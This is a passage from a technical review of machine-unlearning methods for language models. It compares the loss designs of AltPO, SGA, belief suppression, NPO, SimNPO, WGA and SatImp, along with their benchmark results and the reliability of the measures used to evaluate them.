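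Training a model to invent answers about some topics can also lead it to invent answers about others. According to Mekala and colleagues, RWKU tested a similar DPO method on real public figures without a retain term. The model wrote more fluently than after NPO, but it also began to invent facts about people it was supposed to remember. AltPO's retain term is meant to prevent this, and on TOFU the model's utility score held steady with Llama-2-7B and fell only slightly with Llama-3.2-3B. But TOFU's utility questions have known answers, so they would not show whether the model has become more likely to invent answers to questions it could never answer.

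### Smoothed gradient ascent

Smoothed gradient ascent (SGA), from Pang and colleagues, pairs each forget answer with normal data and takes its weights from label smoothing. In ordinary classification with three classes, a label might be (1, 0, 0). Smoothing it with a rate r of 0.3 moves some of the weight to the other classes and gives (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). A rate of −0.3 moves weight in the other direction and gives (1.2, −0.1, −0.1).

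SGA treats the forget answer and its K − 1 companions as the classes and reverses the sign of every weight. With three companions and r = 0.4, the forget answer gets a weight of −0.7 and each companion gets −0.1, so the model unlearns all four answers. It learns the companions only when r is negative.

The weights always add up to −1, so unlearning outweighs learning however negative r becomes. SGA is still GA, with something else for the model to learn at the same time, and unlike AltPO it has no factor that shrinks as the model forgets.

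To choose r, Pang and colleagues look for the value that makes the training step as short as possible, since GA's steps tend to grow out of control. With g_f for the gradient on the forget answer and g_n for the average gradient on the companions, their formula is

r* = (g_f · u) / ‖u‖², where u = g_n − (1 − 1/K) · g_f

This formula has the wrong sign for r. Suppose the two gradients are perpendicular, each has length 1, and K is 4. The formula gives r* = −0.48, which would make the model learn the companions. But under the weights described above, the step is shortest at r = 0.67, where the model unlearns the forget answer and the companions equally strongly. The two values differ because r has one sign in the paper's loss and the opposite sign in the step used to derive the formula. Minimizing the step's length is also a doubtful goal, since the example shows that it can make the model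 unlearn harmless text.

Pang and colleagues report that r* mostly had the same sign as the best values of r in their TOFU experiments. Unless their code uses the opposite sign convention, that agreement counts against the theory. In practice, they fixed r for each run and compared nine nonzero values.

The best value of r differed between models. On TOFU's 1% split with companions mostly from the retain set, OPT-2.7B reached a forget quality of 0.40 with r = −4, compared with 0.05 for GA, while utility fell from 0.485 to 0.475. With Llama-2-7B, no value of r improved on GA's forget quality of 0.007. In an answer about an author's French literary style, the Llama model gave "French" a much higher probability after training with r = −0.8 than with r = 0.2, so learning the companions may have preserved the fact.

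The Harry Potter results show how much the sign of r matters. With Llama-2-7B, perplexity on Wikitext was 9 before unlearning and 47 after GA. Every positive r raised it above 10¹⁸, while r = −0.4 brought it down to 11.5. With OPT-2.7B, the companions did not keep the model usable, since even the best run had a perplexity of nearly 700,000.

The companions differ in content from AltPO's alternates. For TOFU, GPT-4o-mini wrote polite refusals, which avoid falsehoods but have the drawbacks of a template. For the news articles, it moved events to invented countries, which is a sensible way to avoid false claims about real people. A fatal train crash in Greece, for example, became a bus collision in "Eldoria". For Harry Potter, though, two of the three companions in the paper's example say that Harry survived an attack by the dark wizard Voldemort. Training on them may remove the book's wording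 while teaching the plot again.

### Pushing down the model's own answers

AltPO and SGA add text for the model to learn, whereas *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds more text for it to unlearn. The researchers, two of whom also worked on WGA and SatImp, argue that when a loss lowers the probability of one answer, the probability moves to other answers that were already likely under the model, and that many of these are paraphrases.

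One of their TOFU examples is hard to explain in any other way. The forget answer names a novel, "The Village That Vanished", and after NPO the model still gave the exact title in a differently worded sentence. Other examples are weaker. A model that had never heard of Hsiao Yun-Hwa might well guess that she writes in English, and in another case the supposedly leaked birthplace was already in the question.

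Li and colleagues also tested the claim more systematically. They collected a range of replies from the original model, sorted them by likelihood, and had a judge model compare their meaning with the forget answer. The most likely replies were closest in meaning to that answer. Replies from the NPO model were nearly as close, and much closer than those from a retrained model. Early in training, both GA and NPO made the original model's most likely replies more likely while making the forget answer less likely. GA later made these replies unlikely too, but NPO left them likely.

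They call the model's likely outputs its beliefs and propose two ways to suppress them. The token version, BS-T, builds a target t for each position from the correct token and the model's own k likeliest tokens:

t = (1 − λ) · (1 on the correct token, 0 elsewhere) + λ · (the model's probabilities for its top k tokens, rescaled to add up to 1)

It then minimizes Σ_v t(v) · log p(v), treating t as fixed. Here λ sets the share of the top tokens and is not the retain weight. With λ = 0, the loss is the GA loss.

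The intention is to push down the alternatives along with the correct token, but the formula does this only when the model is very uncertain. A small step changes each token's score in proportion to p(v) − t(v). For one of the alternatives in the top k, that equals p(v) · (1 − λ/S), where S is the total probability of the top k tokens. It is negative only if λ exceeds S. Take four tokens with A as the correct one, k = 3 and λ = 0.5:

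| Token | Probability | Score change, GA | Score change, BS-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| B | 20% | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| C | 9% | +0.09 | +0.04 |
| D | 1% | +0.01 | +0.01 |

B and C still rise, but only half as fast, and the downward push on A is also halved. When the top tokens hold nearly all the probability, BS-T is close to GA with a smaller forget weight. Li and colleagues mention that a temperature can flatten the model's probabilities before they go into the target, which would push some alternatives down. In their plots, the most likely replies become less probable under BS-T. The runs may have used such a temperature, or the effect may come from parameters that the tokens share.

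The sequence version, BS-S, is more direct. It samples up to five complete replies to each forget prompt and adds them to the forget set. On TOFU, it matters when these replies are sampled. If the model predicts each token of a twenty-token answer with a probability of 0.99, 82% of samples at the ordinary temperature will be exact copies of that answer. Sampling again during training finds the paraphrases that have replaced it. Li and colleagues sampled repeatedly in their experiments, but their theorem covers only replies sampled once in advance.

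In the next table, the TOFU columns give a forgetting score, which combines four measures including ES, and then utility. Higher values are better for both. The MUSE column gives verbatim memorization, knowledge of the forget set and knowledge of the retain set.

| Method | TOFU 10%, Llama-3.2-1B | TOFU 10%, Llama-3.1-8B | MUSE news, Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA with retain training | 0.49 / 0.56 | 0.45 / 0.55 | 32.5 / 34.8 / 46.0 |
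| NPO | 0.58 / 0.58 | 0.57 / 0.70 | 29.1 / 32.9 / 46.5 |
| WGA | 0.47 / 0.62 | 0.41 / 0.70 | 37.1 / 57.3 / 47.8 |
| BS-T | 0.56 / 0.62 | 0.57 / 0.70 | 28.4 / 32.8 / 46.0 |
| BS-S | 0.59 / 0.63 | 0.58 / 0.71 | 27.1 / 32.5 / 47.7 |
| Retrained | 0.58 / 0.71 | 0.57 / 0.75 | 20.2 / 31.7 / 56.0 |

BS-S is usually the best method here, but it forgets only very slightly more than NPO. Its clearest gain on TOFU is in the smaller model's utility, which is surprising for a method that aims at more thorough forgetting. On WMDP, BS-S lowered biosecurity accuracy to 26% and kept 54% on MMLU, compared with 27% and 44% for NPO. RMU kept 55% on MMLU, but its biosecurity accuracy was higher, at 29%.

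The case for BS-S is that automatic measures overlook paraphrases, so these scores were unlikely to settle the matter. The judge's comparison is more relevant, and both versions beat the older methods there. But the printed instructions for the similarity rating are contradictory. A 5 means that unlearning succeeded, but it also means that the response is identical in meaning to the answer the model should have forgotten. A judge could follow either rule, so the ratings are hard to interpret.

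A loss that pushes down the alternatives and offers nothing in their place can produce false or incoherent replies, as the samples show. Asked which language Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in, the BS-T model named a Taiwanese dialect, a fluent falsehood of the kind AltPO deliberately trains models to give. The BS-S model's reply included the phrase "translation agony-the-force-is-with-hers-win linguistic language". Repeated sampling may contribute to this incoherence, because BS-S continues to suppress whatever harmless reply replaces the true answer.

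### When does a positive answer help?

AltPO and BS-S both sample about five answers to each forget prompt, but AltPO trains the model toward its samples and BS-S trains it away from them. Both approaches can be right because the samples differ. AltPO prompts for changed facts and so mostly gets false answers, while BS-S uses the plain question and at first mostly gets true ones.

Training should raise or lower the probability of a sampled answer depending on whether it contains the fact, but neither method checks this. One of AltPO's alternative answers about the author Rajeev Majumdar says he was born in Dhaka. Li and colleagues applied a different unlearning method to a TOFU model, and its output also gave Dhaka as his hometown, so AltPO was probably teaching a true detail again. Mekala and colleagues found that alternatives from an ordinary Llama-2-7B, which had never been trained on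 TOFU, worked almost as well, with a forget quality of 0.71. Using such a model, when one is available, avoids this kind of leak. Otherwise, a developer could have a judge sort the samples, then lower the probability of those that state the fact and use the rest as preferred answers.

An alternative answer is most useful when people will keep asking about the forgotten subject and need a readable reply. It does not replace the negative example, as the runs with alternative answers alone show. For hazardous knowledge, a refusal is better than an invented procedure that someone might try to follow. When the subject is a real person, "I don't know" is safer than a made-up biography, even though a retrained model might well have made one up.

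## Which design choices matter when methods are compared?

A paper that proposes a forgetting loss usually reports that the loss beats NPO. But the new loss often differs from NPO in several ways, and the result also depends on the learning rate, the length of training and the choice of score. Comparing the weights makes it easier to see which differences could matter.

### Seven weights

Each loss in the table multiplies the gradient of the log-likelihood by a weight. Here, p is the probability of the whole answer, p_t is the probability of one token, p̄ is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, and n is the number of tokens. FLAT's factor c_f depends on the mean token probability and the chosen divergence. "Optional" means the loss itself uses no retain data, although most tests add a retain term.

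| Loss | Weight | Unit weighted | Reference model | Positive answer | Retain data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 1 | None | No | No | Optional |
| NPO | 2p^β / (p^β + p_ref^β) | Answer | Yes | No | Optional |
| SimNPO | (1/n) · 2e^γ p̄^β / (1 + e^γ p̄^β) | Answer | No | No | Optional |
| WGA | p_t^α | Token | No | No | Optional |
| TNPO | 2p_t^β / (p_t^β + p_ref,t^β) | Token | Yes | No | Optional |
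| SatImp | p_t^β1 · (1 − p_t)^β2 | Token | No | No | Optional |
| FLAT | c_f · p_t / n | Token, with one factor for the answer | No | Template | Not used |

The formulas look more different than they are in practice, because most of them have an exponent that controls how quickly the weight falls. Suppose every token in a twenty-token answer drops from a probability of 0.99 to 0.7. Direct calculation gives the share of the starting weight that is left:

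| Loss | Setting | Share of starting weight |
|---|---|---|
| GA | – | 100% |
| NPO | β = 0.1 | 67% |
| NPO | β = 0.5 | 6% |
| SimNPO | β = 2.5, γ = 0 | 59% |
| SimNPO | β = 4.5, γ = 0 | 34% |
| WGA | α = 1 | 71% |
| WGA | α = 5 | 18% |
| TNPO | β = 4 | 40% |
| SatImp | β1 = 5, β2 = 1 | 530% |
| FLAT | KL | 53% |

SatImp's weight rises because it starts very small on tokens the model assigns high probability. Changing NPO's β from 0.1 to 0.5 alters the weight more than replacing NPO at 0.1 with any other loss in the table except SatImp. Published tests have used both values, so two papers that each report a result for "NPO" may have tested quite different losses.

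### One loss, two results

The papers on WGA and SatImp share two researchers, and both tested NPO with a retain term on TOFU's 5% split with Llama-2-7B. Wang and colleagues, who proposed WGA, report an ES of 0.17 on the retain set. Yang and colleagues, who proposed SatImp, report 0.58. Other losses also scored higher in the second paper:

| ES on the retain set | Wang and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
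|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.83 | about 0.85 |
| GA | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| WGA, exponent 5 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.17 | 0.58 |

GA and WGA each gained about 0.2, which suggests that a shared part of the set-up changed, such as the learning rate or the form or strength of the retain term. The stopping point is an unlikely cause because both papers trained for five epochs with batches of 16.

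NPO gained twice as much, so its own settings probably matter too. Wang and colleagues chose β = 0.5 with a procedure that mixes the parameters from before and after unlearning. For this model, they let the mixture lose at most 5% of its performance on other data and chose the setting whose mixture had forgotten most. The published scores evidently come from the unmixed models, since NPO's retain-set ES had fallen by 79%, and a setting that does well after mixing can score poorly without it.

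The relative strength of the forgetting term also matters. In Yang and colleagues' tests, weighting every token by 0.5 in NPO raised ES from 0.58 to 0.68 on the retain set, but also from 0.11 to 0.20 on the forget set. Some scores also make the differences look larger than others do. The NPO model with a retain-set ES of 0.17 had lost 79% of its original ES but only 17% of its model utility.

### Why the rankings disagree

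The same losses finish in different orders in different papers. These comparisons all use TOFU, and the best method comes first:

| Comparison | Score | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, 5% and 10% splits | Forget quality | SimNPO, NPO |
| Shao and colleagues, 1% split | Forget quality | NPO, SimNPO, SatImp |
| Koh and colleagues, 10% split, Llama-3.2-1B | Forget quality | NPO, WGA, SatImp |
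| Yang and colleagues, 5% split | ES on the forget set | WGA, SatImp, NPO, SimNPO |
| Yüce and colleagues, 10% split, Llama-3.1-8B | Forgetting minus damage | SatImp, SimNPO, WGA, NPO |

The rankings disagree partly because the scores reflect different goals. Forget quality measures similarity to a retrained model, and it ranks NPO above the token-weighted losses. The last two scores rise as more is removed, and they reverse that order. The 2026 papers by Shao, Koh and Yüce and their colleagues each test several of these losses under one protocol, so using one protocol does not make the rankings agree when the goals differ.

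The goal doesn't explain the results for SimNPO, which beats NPO in two of these comparisons and loses to it in two. Even one paper can support either order. *UnlearningSoup*, which uses both losses as baselines, combines forgetting and retention in one score, where lower is better:

100 · √(ES_forget² + (1 − ES_retain)²)

This formula, applied to Yang and colleagues' results for Llama-2-7B, gives NPO 35 and SimNPO 36 on the 1% split, 43 and 38 on the 5% split, and 37 and 43 on the 10% split. SimNPO forgets less than NPO on all three splits, but on the 5% split it retains enough to get the better overall score.

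*UnlearningSoup* also reports that, on TOFU's 10% split with Llama-3.2-1B, the training loss kept improving while the balance between forgetting and retention first improved and then got worse. The loss therefore doesn't show when to stop, and a comparison after a fixed number of epochs may measure one method near its best point and another well past it. The best model was often a weighted average of the finished models' parameters. Settings that worked well on one model or data set also often failed on another. Qizhou Wang and Bo Han, who worked on WGA and SatImp, also worked on *UnlearningSoup*, so these criticisms apply to their own methods too.

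### The same models in two orders

*OpenUnlearning* provides a more independent comparison, though two of its researchers also proposed AltPO. It tested eight methods on TOFU's 10% split with Llama-3.2-1B and planned 27 tuning runs for each. It did not test WGA, TNPO, SatImp or FLAT.

The results combine ten measures into three scores from 0 to 1. Forgetting is the harmonic mean of four measures of memorization, reversed so that a higher score means less knowledge. Privacy measures how closely the model resembles a retrained one under four membership-inference attacks. Utility combines TOFU's model utility with a classifier's judgement of whether replies to forget questions are gibberish, both relative to the model before unlearning. The last two columns give the harmonic mean with and without privacy:

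| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | All three | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| GA with retain training | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

When the ranking includes privacy, SimNPO comes first of the eight methods and GA comes last. Without privacy, GA comes first and SimNPO drops to sixth. Both rankings use the same models, so differences in tuning or training cannot explain the reversal.

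The retrained model's score reveals a problem with the second ranking. The paper lists the score as 0.58, the same as in the first ranking, but the formula gives 0.47. At 0.47, the retrained model would rank below six of the eight methods, even though it never saw the forget set. That result makes sense only if the goal is full removal.

The first ranking also has a problem with how the researchers chose each method's settings. They used only forgetting and utility, because privacy scores require a retrained model, which a developer would not have. This favours settings that overshoot on forgetting, which the final score then penalizes. A gentler NPO run might have had a much better privacy score but not been selected.

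SimNPO may have avoided this problem because of the settings it was tested with. The search for NPO covered three learning rates, three retain weights and three values of β. The list of SimNPO settings gives the margin's symbol twice, the second time with values of 0.125 and 0.25. These values are probably for the weight on the forget term, since the paper's symbol for that weight is missing from the list. If so, every SimNPO run had a weak forget term, and there was no aggressive version to select.

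The number of runs also differed slightly between methods. The printed lists allow 27 combinations for NPO and AltPO, 24 for SimNPO and 20 for GA with retain training. In this test, methods still differ after roughly equal tuning, some by a large margin, but their order changes with the score used. *OpenUnlearning* acknowledges that rankings are sensitive to both the score and the selection rule, and releases all the models so that others can try alternatives.

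### Which scores deserve trust?

*OpenUnlearning* also tests the measures themselves, first by checking whether each one can distinguish models that have the knowledge from models that don't. The researchers trained 30 models on the forget facts, presented as the original questions, paraphrases or biographies. Another 30 models never saw these facts but were trained on similar material, such as wrong answers to the same questions or biographies of celebrities. Faithfulness is the chance that a measure gives a randomly chosen model from the first group a higher score than a randomly chosen model from the second.

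The researchers next tested whether a low score lasts. They took about 400 unlearned models, kept those that had lost no more than 20% of their utility and seemed to have forgotten according to the measure being tested, and trained them on the forget set for one epoch. A retrained model also learns from this epoch, so they divided its rise in score by the unlearned model's rise and capped the result at 1. For example, if the retrained model's score rises by 0.3 and the unlearned model's by 0.5, the result is 0.6, which suggests that the unlearned model still held some knowledge that the measure had missed.

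They also reduced the precision of the models' parameters to 4 bits, a form of quantization that adds no knowledge. A reliable measure should not rise afterwards. The results include these:

| Measure | Faithfulness | Relearning | Quantization | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
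| Probability | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Membership inference by loss | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.66 |

Exact memorization is the share of an answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly given the preceding tokens. ES does best overall, which supports its use in the papers on WGA and SatImp. But the test evaluates how well a measure detects knowledge and does not cover overshoot, which ES cannot detect.

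The truth ratio is the most faithful measure, but it is one of the least reliable after relearning. Forget quality is calculated from truth ratios, so a model may pass the forget quality test and still relearn the facts unusually fast. Membership inference is the least reliable measure under quantization, yet it determines the privacy score on which SimNPO ranks first.

These experiments don't show which losses produce the most durable forgetting, because they pool results from all the methods. The quantization test used only models unlearned at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, since quantization is most likely to restore knowledge after training at a low rate. A low rate changes the parameters less, so rounding can undo more of the change. A loss may therefore seem to resist quantization because it was used with a higher learning rate. Fan and colleagues found that SimNPO's forgetting lasted longer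 than NPO's under relearning, but their comparison gave SimNPO a better starting point. It remains unknown whether the differences among the seven weights would survive either attack after equal tuning.

### Comparisons that change one thing

Whole methods are hard to rank, so tests that change a single design choice are more useful. Yang and colleagues ran one such test on granularity, the unit that receives a weight. They compared token, group, example and batch weights using the same formula, though the relative strength of the retain term may have differed between them.

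NPO and TNPO also share a formula, which NPO applies to the whole answer and TNPO to each token. Wang and colleagues ran NPO with β = 0.5 and TNPO with β = 4, which makes NPO five times as sharp on a forty-token answer. Their comparison therefore changed the sharpness as well as the unit. NPO at β = 0.1 would have been a closer match.

The best-controlled evidence is for sharpness, and it comes from Yang and colleagues' tests of different exponents. Changing the sharpness often had a larger effect than switching between named methods. The right exponent varies, however, and Wang and colleagues used 5 for WGA on the two smaller splits and 7 on the 10% split.

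The closest thing to a controlled test of length normalization is Fan and colleagues' comparison of GA with and without division by length, both with a retain term. Division helped a great deal on TOFU. A test of NPO with length normalization and its reference model still in place is also needed, because SimNPO adds the normalization and removes the reference model at the same time.

The only fairly clean test of the reference model is in FLAT's ablations, which run DPO with and without it. Removing it increased forgetting somewhat and barely affected retention, but this was a single run on the 1% split with template answers. The effect on run time is clearer. According to *UnlearningSoup*, an NPO run on Llama-3.2-1B took 20.5 minutes, compared with 10.7 for WGA and 10.5 for GA with retain training. On Llama-3.2-3B, NPO took 31.2 minutes and WGA 19.8. Storing the reference model's probabilities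 in advance, which is possible with JensUn, should remove most of this difference.

*OpenUnlearning* allows a controlled test of the positive answer's effect. NPO, DPO with a template and AltPO use the same form of loss, and the researchers searched the same learning rates, retain weights and values of β for all three. Their forgetting scores were 0.52, 0.56 and 0.63, respectively. Utility was 0.99 for NPO and 0.95 for the other two, and privacy was 0.06 for all three. The positive answer therefore made a modest difference.

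The utility scores are surprising because they include a test for gibberish, and Mekala and colleagues found that NPO's replies to forget questions were often incoherent. The selection rule favored fluent replies this time, so it may have picked a version of NPO that gives more fluent replies. The gibberish classifier may also accept fluent replies that don't fit the question.

Training a model on new answers to the forget questions is not enough for unlearning if the old answers are not also suppressed. When Wang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B this way, forget-set ES on the 5% split rose from 0.77 to 0.84. According to their G-effect analysis, the training removed knowledge only in its early steps, and after that it may even have helped the model relearn.

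Several controlled tests examine the retain term. Wang and colleagues kept NPO as the forget loss and compared three ways to protect other knowledge, judging them by the G-effect rather than by the finished models. Ordinary training on retain data helped, and a KL penalty helped more. Keeping the model's internal representations close to their original values had an unstable effect. On MUSE's news articles, switching between KL and ordinary training changed NPO's final scores more than replacing NPO with GA did.

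Wang, Wei and colleagues ran a controlled comparison of four divergences in FLAT. The results were similar on TOFU but very different on MUSE. No run omitted the divergence, so the benefit of using one remains unproven.

### How much should the positive answer count, and when?

DPO and AltPO give the positive and negative answers the same weight at every step. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised in 2026) examine whether the positive and negative parts of a loss play the same role throughout training. They define negative learning as any part of a loss that lowers the likelihood of selected outputs. Earlier work established the squeezing effect for single steps, and they ask whether it steers the model in a consistent direction over a whole run, especially when the model also learns from positive examples.

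Their method starts from the end of training. They collect the finished model's answers to held-out prompts, call these answers endpoints, and go back to earlier checkpoints to see which parts of the loss were moving the model toward them. With L_end for the average negative log-likelihood of the endpoints and L for one part of the loss, the score is

δ = ∇L_end · ∇L

This is the G-effect computed on the finished model's own answers, so a positive δ means that a small step on L makes the endpoints more likely. Qizhou Wang worked on both papers. DPO's score is the sum of the scores for its positive and negative parts.

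For a step of size η, the score predicts that L_end will fall by ηδ. The error is at most Hη²‖∇L‖²/2, where H limits how fast the gradient of L_end can change. The squared correlation between δ and the actual change after one step was close to 1. However, the researchers trained the models with AdamW, whose steps can differ from the plain gradient steps the score describes.

Besides NPO and DPO, they studied proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), two reinforcement-learning methods. Both have the model generate answers, make those with better-than-expected rewards more likely and make the others less likely. In on-policy distillation, the training signal comes from a teacher model's probabilities instead of rewards. The table shows whether each part moved the model toward the endpoints or away from them:

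| Method and prompts for the endpoints | Positive part | Negative part |
|---|---|---|
| NPO, reworded forget questions | None | Toward |
| DPO, same kind as in training | Toward | No clear effect |
| DPO, related prompts from another data set | Toward, later away | Away, later toward |
| PPO, related prompts from another data set | Toward | Away |
| GRPO, held-out prompts | Toward | Away |
| On-policy distillation, held-out prompts | Toward, away near the end | Toward |

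The NPO runs used TOFU's 5% split, Llama-3.2-1B and 3B, β = 0.1 and no retain term. The score stayed positive through all 70 steps, which Wang, Wang and colleagues take as evidence that NPO gives the model a stable target without specifying one. The evidence is weaker than it seems because the endpoints are whatever training produced, so the steps that led there would normally score above zero. The score also doesn't measure the quality of the endpoints, which could be gibberish. On the 3B model, the two gradients became less aligned during training.

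The researchers used DPO to train Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B on general preference data. With Qwen, the two parts swapped roles between steps 120 and 150. A similar swap occurred with a version of DPO that collected new answer pairs during training, so the fixed data set is not the cause.

They then removed the negative part early in training or the positive part late, when each was pulling away from the endpoints. Both changes lowered the win rate, which they take as a sign that the opposing part is a useful brake. But they didn't strengthen the remaining part to compensate, and negative-only training can damage a model anyway, so the test doesn't isolate the braking effect.

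In PPO and GRPO, the gradient from negative examples opposed the gradient from positive examples throughout. With PPO the two nearly cancelled, although each was substantial. Wang, Wang and colleagues suggest that negative examples keep the model exploring other answers, but their measurements don't show whether it finds better ones.

These results led them to change the balance during training. Their controlled DPO minimizes

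2(1 − λ_t) · positive part + 2λ_t · negative part

where λ_t, which has nothing to do with the retain weight, rises from 0 to 1. At one half, this is ordinary DPO. With Qwen3-1.7B, DPO had a win rate of 72% against the model from before preference training, while alternative schedules for the controlled version reached 84% to 88%. With Llama3-8B, the alternatives reached 70% to 78%, compared with 67%. The judge, GPT-5.5, compared answers without a correction for length, so longer answers may account for some of the gain.

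The evidence for the reinforcement-learning versions is less convincing. In one GRPO experiment, the controlled version scored higher even though the chosen schedule reduced the strength of the negative part by at most 0.1%. A change that small is unlikely to explain the higher score. Chance and the extra settings available for tuning are more plausible explanations.

The paper derives the weights of NPO and DPO but never varies them, so it can't show whether NPO's weight is better than WGA's or SimNPO's. Its conclusion is about the balance between positive and negative examples. A developer using AltPO could try teaching the alternate answers first and shifting toward suppression later, but Wang, Wang and colleagues tested their schedules only on preference training, reasoning and tool use. The late phase would need particular care in unlearning, because once λ_t reaches 1, the loss stops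 training the model on the alternate answers and only the retain term protects its ability to write sensibly.
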